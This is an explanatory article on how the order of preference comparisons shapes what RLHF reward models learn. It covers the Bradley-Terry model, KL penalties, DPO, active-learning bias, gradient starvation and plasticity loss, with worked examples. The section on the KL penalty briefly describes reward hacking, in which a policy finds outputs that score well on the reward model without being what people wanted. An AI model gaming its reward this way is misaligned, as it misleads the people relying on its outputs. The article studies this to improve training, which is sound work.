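# How the order of preference queries shapes what a reward model learns

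## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what "order" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or clips of a simulated robot. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs, so that it scores the preferred output higher than the rejected one. They then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, which is the chatbot or robot controller itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The comparisons arrive over days or weeks, and the reward model learns from them in batches, so a different order might have produced a different reward model and therefore a different policy.

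The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to state that goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but a person can watch two attempts and pick the better one. With 900 such judgements, in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. With text, too, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

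### From a choice to a score

A preference query asks a person or an AI judge which of two outputs is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer proposes an apology, a reason and a new deadline, while the other suggests just saying you were busy. The person picks the polite one. In the robot experiments, the two outputs were clips of one to two seconds, and the contractors could also call them equally good or decline to compare them. An average query took three to five seconds.

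The choice carries no number, yet the reward model has to output one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the polite reply a reward of 2 and the curt one a reward of 1. Then σ(2 − 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to the polite reply. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

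Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from assumptions about how people choose. Each person perceives an output's true reward plus some random error, and picks whichever output looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

Since only the gap counts, rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and a score means nothing on its own. The formula also allows for disagreement, which is common in real data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the example is a coincidence). Christiano and colleagues thought the plain formula's predictions were too extreme for wide gaps, where the probability approaches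 100% although people still misclick. They assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which would lower the 73% to 71%.

The standard measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the polite reply, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the curt one. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The strength of a comparison's effect on the gap between the two replies' scores is one minus the probability of the observed choice, which is 0.27 for the expected polite reply and 0.73 for the surprising curt one.

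The loss over a whole dataset is a sum, so it is the same in any order. Training order can still matter because the update from each comparison depends on how unlikely the result was under the network's current scores, which depend on what it has already learned.

In practice the network is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues show that if only this new layer is trained, training reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most developers make only one pass through the data, because more passes lead the network to memorise it. Most comparisons are therefore used to update the weights only once, at one point in the run.

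*RRC* (2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a score, from generative ones, which write a judgement in words. The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss apply to the discriminative kind.

### The loop, and the leash on the policy

RLHF for language models usually starts with a policy that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. The developers then

1. sample pairs of answers from the policy and send them out as preference queries,
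2. train a reward model on the choices,
3. train the policy to produce answers that score well on the reward model,
4. and, if they have the budget, go back to step 1 with the improved policy.

Repeating these steps is called iterated RLHF, and projects differ in how far they take it. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at once. The robot kept practising while people compared its latest clips and the reward model learned from all the answers so far. They asked questions most often at the start, halving the rate each time the training time doubled, to get a decent reward model early and still leave some questions for later behaviour. The InstructGPT team said the loop could be repeated indefinitely, but took most of its comparisons from policies that had learned only by imitation. Meta went further with its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that human comparisons arrived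 in weekly batches and that the company trained five successive versions of the policy as they came in.

The third step has a well-known weakness. A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that trains hard against it can find outputs that score well without being what people wanted, which is reward hacking. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, or reference policy:

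reward used in training = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference policy gives it. β sets the weight of the penalty. It is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With β at 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its reward.

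*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert writes that most RLHF systems still used the penalty in 2026, though many developers have dropped it for reasoning models, whose training rewards answers that a program can check. The penalty also matters for query order. A strong penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so the pairs in a second round of queries will look much like those in the first, whereas under a weak one they may look quite different.

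### Direct preference optimisation

Much of the evidence on order comes from a method with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the objective above, reward minus KL penalty, which has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π\*, takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it very expensive to estimate, and the formula is of little direct use. But one can turn it round and solve for the reward:

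r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x) term, so it cancels. The resulting expression predicts human choices using only quantities a language model can compute, and the policy can train on it with the same cross-entropy loss as before.

If β = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the polite reply and halved that of the curt one, the two log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.69. Their difference, times 0.5, is 0.69, and σ(0.69) is two thirds. The policy therefore implies a 67% probability that people will prefer the polite reply, even though it doesn't output a score.

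For this reason the log-ratio counts as an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, policies can represent every pattern of preferences that Bradley-Terry reward models can. Their proof does not cover how the two learn. In DPO the same network learns the preferences and writes the answers, and when training begins from the reference policy, every implicit reward starts at exactly zero. A finding about order in DPO is therefore a reason to expect something similar in a separate reward model, but does not establish it. Standard DPO also uses a fixed set of pairs, while Lambert describes online variants that generate new pairs from the current policy during training.

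### Four things that people call order

*Training order* is the sequence in which the learner receives a fixed set of comparisons. *Collection order* refers to when each comparison is gathered, and therefore which version of the policy wrote its two outputs. *Adaptive selection*, or active learning, means choosing the next query based on earlier answers. Order can also mean the sequence of pairs that one labeller judges in a sitting.

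Suppose two projects have the same four comparisons about the professor's email: a polite reply beat a rude one, a polite reply beat a curt one, a reply with a new deadline beat one without, and a short excuse beat a long one. One project trains on them in this order, with the obvious contrasts first, and the other shuffles them. The projects differ only in training order.

A third project collects only the first two comparisons, trains its policy on them, and then collects more. The policy now writes only polite replies that include a deadline, so the labellers compare one polite apology with another and never judge a reply that lacks a deadline. A fourth project leaves its policy unchanged but trains several reward models on the first two comparisons. The models all predict that the reply with a deadline will win, so the project skips that pair and asks about one on which they disagree.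 The third and fourth projects therefore have different comparisons from the first two projects, and reordering the data would not make the datasets match.

Real projects show both kinds of difference. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit, memorising its training examples and doing worse on new ones. When the team grouped the same pairs so that all those from a prompt were in one training step, the overfitting stopped. However, grouping also reduced the number of separate updates in which each answer took part, and that may be the whole explanation.

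*Llama 2* gives the clearest record of collection order. The share of near-ties rose sharply over 14 batches, which Meta attributes to the improving policy, because two good answers are harder to tell apart. Part of the rise in difficulty was deliberate, since Meta asked its labellers to write fairly simple prompts for the first model and more complex ones as the project went on. Its late comparisons therefore differ from its early ones in both the prompts and the policy that answered them.

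Liu and colleagues provide the math for adaptive selection. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in an answer is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that A wins. For the pair with rewards 2 and 1, this is 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25. For a pair with a reward gap of 5, it is below 0.01 because the answer is almost certain in advance. Other things equal, the first question provides about thirty times as much information as the second. But P comes from the current reward model, so different early answers would make different questions look informative.

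The order in which a labeller sees the pairs can change their answers, even when the pairs stay the same. Reward models treat each judgement as independent of the last, and Lambert lists preference shift over a long run of labelling among the things this assumption misses. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the problem to the field's origins in control engineering, where a given action in a given state always earns the same reward, an assumption that doesn't fit human preferences because they drift.

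Outside an experiment, these things usually vary together. When a team trains on each week's batch as it arrives, the collection order is also the training order, which isn't the case if the team pools the batches and trains from scratch. The labellers change as well. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weekly deliveries, the first few of which serve for calibration and lose more data to poor quality. By week five, the responses come from a better policy and the labellers comparing them are more practised, so either could explain an improvement in the reward model.

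Researchers in this field hold four views about order. One is that order doesn't matter, because the same comparisons define the same best fit and enough training will reach it. Another is that the first comparisons determine which features of an output the network uses, and later ones only adjust the details. A third is that training should follow a curriculum, a planned order that starts with easy comparisons and leaves close calls until the network has learned the broad distinctions. Finally, some researchers who focus mainly on collection think new comparisons should use outputs from the policy as it improves, because a reward model is unreliable on kinds of output that nobody has compared yet.

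## The view that order should not matter if the comparisons are the same

The argument that order doesn't matter starts with an ideal learner, which assigns a probability to every possible reward function and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer. For this learner, the order of the answers provably makes no difference. The argument can be extended to ordinary training, adaptively selected questions, and retraining on shuffled data, but each extension needs an extra assumption. Real reward models violate most of these assumptions, though some violations matter only for the order of training and others only for the order in which answers are collected.

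### Bayesian updating

Suppose a learner starts with even odds on two possibilities about emails to a professor. Either politeness adds one point to a reply's reward, or it adds nothing. A labeller then compares a polite reply with a blunt one for each of three emails, and picks the polite reply twice and the blunt reply once.

If politeness is worth a point, the Bradley-Terry model gives a polite win a probability of 0.73 and a blunt win 0.27. If it is worth nothing, each has a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that politeness is worth a point by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1.46 for a polite win and 0.54 for a blunt win. The table shows the corresponding probability.

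| Order of answers | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polite, polite, blunt | 50% | 59% | 68% | 53% |
| polite, blunt, polite | 50% | 59% | 44% | 53% |
| blunt, polite, polite | 50% | 35% | 44% | 53% |

The beliefs differ along the way but agree at the end, because 1.46 × 1.46 × 0.54 is 1.15 in any order. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the general rule for a robot arm that learns what its user wants:

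belief after n answers ∝ prior × P(answer 1 | query 1, w) × … × P(answer n | query n, w)

Here w is the list of weights the reward gives to features of the robot's movement, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, apply the same rule to driving styles one answer at a time. They multiply the current belief by the probability of the latest answer. Both procedures end at the same belief.

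The rule assumes that each answer depends only on the query and the weights, which is false if a labeller's standards shift during labelling. It also assumes that the learner computes each update exactly. If the learner keeps only an approximate summary of its belief after each answer and discards the answer itself, its final belief can depend on the order of the answers.

### A loss with one minimum

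Developers of language models fit one network by reducing the cross-entropy loss, rather than keeping a probability for every possible reward function. The two approaches are closely related, because minus the logarithm of the product above is a sum, with one cross-entropy term for each comparison and one term for the prior. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, its term is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, a common form of regularisation. The minimum of the regularised loss is therefore the single most probable set of weights, and it is the same for any order of the data, but training has to reach it.

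In the simplest case it does. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers freeze a language model and train only its new last layer. For a pair whose features differ by the vector x, the curvature of the loss is

P(1 − P) · x xᵀ

where P is the predicted probability that the first output wins. The curvature is never negative in any direction, so the loss is convex. It has the shape of a bowl, without separate dips in which training could get stuck.

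A convex loss can still have many minima or none. If both replies in every pair are polite and they differ only in whether they propose a new deadline, the data determine the weight for deadlines, but any weight for politeness fits equally well. And if the reply with a deadline wins every time, a larger weight always fits better, so there is no finite best fit. The squared penalty solves both problems by curving the loss upward in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. Any training method that reaches this minimum will produce the same reward model regardless of the order of the comparisons.

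Zhu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated weights. With d features and n comparisons, the bound is roughly proportional to √(d/n), at least for the combinations of features that the pairs cover, so quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves it. The formula does not include the order of the comparisons.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the training method reaches the minimum. That usually takes many passes through the data, and according to Lambert most developers make one. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, for politeness, which starts at zero, and the model learns from the same three answers with a step size of 1. A polite win raises the weight by 1 − P and a blunt win lowers it by P.

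- With the blunt win last, the weight goes to 0.50, then 0.88, and ends at 0.17.
- With the blunt win first, it goes to −0.50, then 0.12, and ends at 0.59.

The best fit without a penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. The loss is convex, so the difference between the two runs comes only from stopping after one pass. A step size of 0.1 shrinks that difference from 0.42 to about 0.005, but neither weight gets above 0.06. Many passes with shrinking steps would bring both weights to 0.69. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that real datasets contain thousands of comparisons, and that one pass through a large, shuffled dataset with small steps can come close to the best fit of a convex loss.

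Deep networks don't have a convex loss. Liu and colleagues write that developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the weights on them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's features could change too, and say they fixed theirs for simplicity. An appendix extends their analysis to non-linear rewards, where the true reward function still has the lowest expected loss, whichever pairs people compare. However, the bound on the error then includes a term that doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and it is an open question whether a better analysis could remove it. Training isn't guaranteed to end near the true reward function. Early updates may influence which local minimum the network reaches, and one proposed mechanism is primacy bias, a lasting loss of ability to learn later data.

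Whether OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT overfitted depended on how the developers batched the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with fixed features, developers can split a labeller's ranking of several answers into separate pairs, as OpenAI did, and still recover the true weights, though less efficiently than by using the whole ranking. But their proof concerns the best fit, which does not depend on batching, so it does not cover this effect.

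None of this shows that order effects are large, because two networks can differ in every weight and still rank almost all pairs of answers the same way. Without convexity, the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Adaptive selection seems to break the argument, since different early answers lead to different later questions. For a Bayesian learner it doesn't. The probability of a whole record of questions and answers is

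P(query 1) × P(answer 1 | query 1, w) × P(query 2 | query 1, answer 1) × P(answer 2 | query 2, w) × …

The factors for the queries don't contain w, because the selection rule uses only earlier queries and answers, which are already in the record. These factors are the same for every candidate reward function, so they cancel when the learner rescales its probabilities to add up to one. This leaves the earlier formula, so the learner can ignore how the queries were chosen.

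This only works if the rule uses nothing outside the record. Suppose an engineer overhears the labellers complaining about long answers, chooses the next pairs accordingly and never records the complaint. The choice of pairs then contains information about w, and the query factors no longer cancel. Deleting answers that seem implausible causes a worse problem, because whether an answer stays in the record then depends on what the answer was.

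Even when the learner can ignore the selection rule, order affects how much it learns. Bıyık and colleagues considered a robot that can learn from demonstrations, in which the user guides its arm through the task, and from comparison queries that the robot chooses. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the user gives it, but the robot can choose more informative queries if it already has a rough idea of the reward. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how people behave, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with comparisons. The two orders produce different queries and therefore different data, but the learner draws valid conclusions from either dataset.

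This view holds only if one of the candidate reward functions is right. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) recount that MacKay noticed in 1992 that active learning produces unrepresentative data, but dismissed the problem by appeal to the likelihood principle. Under this principle, data should affect conclusions only through the probability each hypothesis assigns to them. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the principle is controversial and that using it here assumes a well-specified model, one where the truth is among the hypotheses. MacKay himself warned in the abstract of *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* that all his criteria for choosing data depend on a correct set of hypotheses, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

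Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested this weakness with simulated people who accepted or declined gambles, such as even odds of winning or losing $10. The learner selected 100 questions from a pool of 200 gambles, either at random or by picking the most informative one each time. It assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk.

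When the simulated people followed that theory, both methods came close to the best possible predictions, and the informative questions got there faster. The team then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, and left the learner's assumption unchanged. Over 1,000 simulations, the informative questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. Letting the learner assume noisier choices reduced the damage.

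A simpler test by Sloman and colleagues helps isolate the cause. In linear regression, the most informative inputs don't depend on the answers, so a researcher could list them before the experiment starts. The bias still appeared when the team fitted a straight line to data from a curve, and again when they restricted the range of inputs. The harm therefore came from an unrepresentative mix of questions, which can arise when a learner reacts to earlier answers or when a policy changes during a project.

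### When no reward function fits all the preferences

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley-Terry loss does with the mix. They show that the expected loss equals

constant + Z · average over pairs of KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference)

The KL divergence measures the error in the predicted probability for one pair of outputs, and Z is a scaling constant. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If some available reward function matches every preference, all the errors can be zero and the weighting doesn't matter. Otherwise, training reduces errors on common pairs by allowing larger errors on rare ones.

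Suppose people like longer answers up to a point. Early on, the policy writes short answers, and the longer one wins 60 of 80 comparisons. Later it writes long answers, and the longer one wins only 5 of 20. The reward model has a single weight w, a bonus for the longer answer in a pair, so it predicts the same probability σ(w) that the longer answer wins, whether both are short or long. The best fit matches the longer answer's overall share of wins, so w = log(wins/losses).

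| Training data | Longer answer wins | Longer answer loses | Best w | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 60 | 20 | +1.10 | 75% |
| Late only | 5 | 15 | −1.10 | 25% |
| All | 65 | 35 | +0.62 | 65% |

A policy trained on the combined model would keep lengthening its answers, although people now prefer the shorter one three times out of four. This happens because 80 of the 100 comparisons are early ones, and training order has no effect on it. The loss is convex with one minimum, and every shuffle of the comparisons leads there. If the project had collected 20 early and 80 late comparisons with the same shares of wins, w would be −0.62. With the current early data, the project would need 80 late comparisons, four times as many as it has, to bring w down to zero.

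The team could train on the late data alone, but this would raise the standard error of w, which is 1/√(nP(1 − P)) for this model, from 0.21 to 0.52. It would be better to give short and long texts separate weights. The model then fits weights of +1.10 and −1.10, and the ratio of early to late comparisons affects only how precisely it estimates each one. Even this model cannot estimate the second weight until the first long texts arrive.

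A large network can represent a preference for moderate length, so with enough data it should avoid this mistake. Other mismatches persist however large the network is, because they come from the Bradley-Terry model. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot capture the preferences perfectly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that produced the outputs. Since the policy changes during iterated RLHF, collection order can then matter even with unlimited data and perfect training.

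Differences between labellers can have a similar effect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses choices that depend on something the reward model doesn't observe, such as who is judging. It proves that standard training then combines the conflicting preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the alternatives. An answer's score therefore depends on which alternatives it was compared with.

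The assumed level of noise can be wrong too. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how reliably people choose, using a coefficient that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. It averaged 1.6 when people only compared two drives, and 5.65 when they also named the feature that decided their choice. With a reward gap of 0.5, people would pick the better drive 69% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second, though the selection method may have chosen easier pairs in the second case. A learner that assumed one coefficient for both kinds of query would give some answers too much weight and others too little. The order of the queries still wouldn't change its final belief, but the error in that belief would depend on how many of each kind it had asked.

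How much harm misspecification does in practice is less clear. Farquhar and colleagues devised a correction for active learning that gives an example less weight the more likely the selection rule was to pick it. The correction improved linear regression. In neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to classify small images from few labelled examples, it removed the statistical bias but made no difference to the results or made them slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Flexible networks overfit, which makes their errors look too small, while choosing hard examples makes the errors look too large. This is weak evidence about reward models, but it is a reason not to assume that an unrepresentative mix always does harm.

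### Shuffling and retraining

A team that accepts the case for ignoring order can pool all the comparisons whenever a new batch arrives, shuffle them and retrain the reward model from its original starting weights. No batch is then systematically first or last, so any remaining effect of training order is random variation between runs. The team can measure this variation by training on several shuffles and reduce it by averaging the resulting scores. This answers much of the worry about deep networks and single passes, because random variation cannot consistently favour early or late data.

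However, shuffling doesn't change which comparisons are in the pool, so in the length example the weight stays at +0.62. It also can't undo the influence of earlier reward models. The policy that wrote the late answers had trained against a reward model fitted to the early ones, so a different first batch could have led to different answers for people to compare. Liu and colleagues liken this shift in outputs to the feedback loops in adaptive data analysis. They write that methods for putting valid error bars on a reward model under these conditions remain largely undeveloped. A team may therefore be unable to tell from the pooled data how much its early choices still influence the scores.

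## The view that early feedback fixes what the model attends to

When a team keeps training the same reward model as each batch of comparisons arrives, the early comparisons shape the network that the later ones have to change. Retraining on a shuffled pool avoids this because there is no first batch. According to the lock-in view, the early influence lasts. The network first learns whichever feature predicts people's choices most easily, such as answer length. Once that feature explains the choices, little error is left from which to learn anything subtler. Long training on early data may also make the network worse at learning in general, whatever the later data contain. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from agents that play games or control simulated robots, and only a handful of experiments involve reward models.

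### How one feature crowds out another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which a network was trained to tell dogs from cats using photos in which the dogs were artificially bright and the cats artificially dark. The network ended up classifying by brightness alone. The whiskers and body shapes were still in the photos, but each appeared far less often than the difference in brightness, and the network did not learn them. The paper calls this gradient starvation, after the gradient, which is the change to the weights that training computes from the errors.

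Preference data can produce the same effect. Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, quality and length, and both weights start at zero. In every early pair, the preferred answer is better by one unit of quality and longer by two units, a difference of (1, 2). Each update then adds

step size × (1 − P) × (1, 2)

to the two weights, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual choice. The weight for length grows twice as fast because the answers differ twice as much in length. The table follows the weights as the margin, the gap between the two answers' scores, increases.

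| Margin | Weight for quality | Weight for length | 1 − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.018 |

At a margin of 4, the model assigns a probability of 98% to each choice and the updates are 28 times smaller than at the start, so the weight for quality has almost stopped growing. If the two answers in each pair had been equally long, the same margin would have required a weight of 4 for quality. If the preferred answer had been longer by three units instead of two, the weight for quality would have been only 0.4 at that margin.

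*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this last observation into a definition. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second, or in symbols

dz₂\* / d(s₁²) < 0

where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂\* is the response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights, when two features differ in strength and partly overlap in the examples. The proof covers two-way classification with the cross-entropy loss, which Bradley-Terry reward models also use.

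However, z₂\* describes the endpoint of training, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples in this nearly linear setting. Order affects starvation only if the early comparisons contain a different mix of features from the late ones, and training on the late ones stops before it has undone the effect of that difference.

The best evidence that starvation matters in practice is that a remedy for it works. The remedy replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that its updates vanish. *Gradient Starvation* tested this on handwritten digits whose colour matched the correct label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly with standard training and 68.4% with the new penalty, where label noise capped the score at 75%. The modified network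 still learned to use colour, but it also learned the shapes. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, so the reported gain is optimistic.

The same remedy helped with celebrity photos, in which hair colour correlated with gender. Accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training photos, rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

### Pairs that set the features against each other

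Suppose we now give the trained reward model from the example a pair in which the better answer is shorter, a difference of (1, −2). The margin is 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4, so the model confidently predicts the wrong choice. The factor 1 − P is 0.92, about fifty times as large as for another early pair, and the update raises the weight for quality and lowers the weight for length.

With a step size of 0.1, the model takes more than 110 updates on early pairs to reach the margin of 4, but only seven updates on the conflicting pair to get that pair right. The weights are then 1.32 for quality and 0.57 for length. A model that is confidently wrong is the easiest to correct, provided that the data contradict it. A pair of equally long answers would also help, since after the early pairs the model gives the better one only a 69% chance and can still learn from it. In this simple case, then, lock-in occurs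 only if the later data contain neither conflicting pairs nor pairs of equal length.

Sometimes the training data contains no examples that separate two features. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds in which an agent should walk to a goal while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in the training examples always walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success as well as reaching the goal does. Examples in which the agent stops somewhere else would separate the two. With standard training, some runs learned to reward the right feature and others the spurious one, depending on the random seed. In a version with lava between the agent and the goal, the final policies' average return over five seeds was 8.7,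 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Small, arbitrary differences in training can therefore determine which feature the model learns to reward, and the order of the comparisons could plausibly be one such difference.

Chatbot data usually contain conflicting pairs, at least for length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three datasets and found that people or automatic labels favoured the longer answer in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, so the shorter answer won more than a third of the time. By the logic of the example, this should have kept the weight for length small. Yet among several answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72.

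To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed the margin of every training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the reward models had learned little from most pairs. Their confident predictions mostly followed length, and the great majority of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Those mistakes should have produced large corrections. One likely reason the mistakes persisted is that quality is harder to detect than length in real text, whereas in the example the two are equally easy. A conflicting pair penalizes the network for relying on length, but the network can only replace length with a feature it can compute.

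Removing the surplus of pairs won by longer answers gave mixed results. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. On a set of artificially generated dialogues, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On a third dataset, of answers to general questions, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy dropped to 53%, little better than guessing. Newer data have similar skews. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset behind several leading reward models, and found that superficial stylistic features were more common in the answers people chose.

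These findings about reward models support the claim that easy features dominate, but not the claim that early comparisons do, because none of the studies varied the order of the comparisons.

### What a deep network adds

The example has one weight per feature, but in a deep network a signal passes through several layers, and the product of their weights determines its effect. Suppose each feature passes through two weights that both start at 0.1, so its overall weight is 0.01. The update to each weight is now proportional to the other weight on the same path, so once a feature's weights are larger than those of other features, they also grow faster.

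With very small steps, training on the (1, 2) pairs up to a margin of 4 gives overall weights of 0.14 for quality and 1.93 for length. Length now has 14 times the weight of quality, instead of twice. A conflicting pair still produces a large correction, with 1 − P at 0.98, but at first nearly all of it goes into reducing the weight for length. The weight for quality starts low and recovers slowly. Depth therefore makes the early imbalance much worse in this example, but not permanent.

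A deep network also has to construct its features, and the order in which it does so has a lasting effect on them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to give two answers about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy answer was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new strings, but the easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the last layer before the output.

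The team then trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Because the networks might also have stored the hard feature in pieces, the team counted every pattern of the four digits as part of it. By that measure, the gap disappeared when the networks learned the hard feature first but remained large when they learned both together. Order and difficulty therefore both contributed to the gap.

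Accuracy was the same in every case, so this is evidence about internal representations, not behaviour. The difference could still matter for robustness, because flipping the hard answer took a much smaller disturbance of the hidden layer than flipping the easy one. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were exceptions and ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. Each feature in these experiments also had its own output, so training pushed the network to learn both. A reward model combines all features into one score, so once one feature predicts the choices, training doesn't push the model to learn the others.

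### Losing the ability to learn

So far, the network has learned little because little error was left. A more serious possibility is that it can no longer learn much even when the error is large. Researchers call this plasticity loss. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing two networks on the latest data:

plasticity loss = (error of a network trained on the earlier data and then the latest) − (error of a fresh network trained on the latest data alone)

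A positive result means that the earlier training has done harm.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that stores experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. In one condition, they paused after the first 100 experiences and updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone. Normal training then resumed, but the robot still had not recovered after nearly a million new experiences.

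In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the problem was the data or the network. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. When they gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh weights and otherwise identical settings, the new agent learned quickly. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from them.

The remedy was to reset some or all layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of the results, using the best settings for each method.

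| Algorithm | Tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | simulated robots | all | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | simulated robots, from images | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The improvements ranged from 26% to 34%. They were larger when the agent trained more often on each experience. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. Resets had no real benefit on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset was very harmful, which confirms that the problem was in the weights and not in the stored data.

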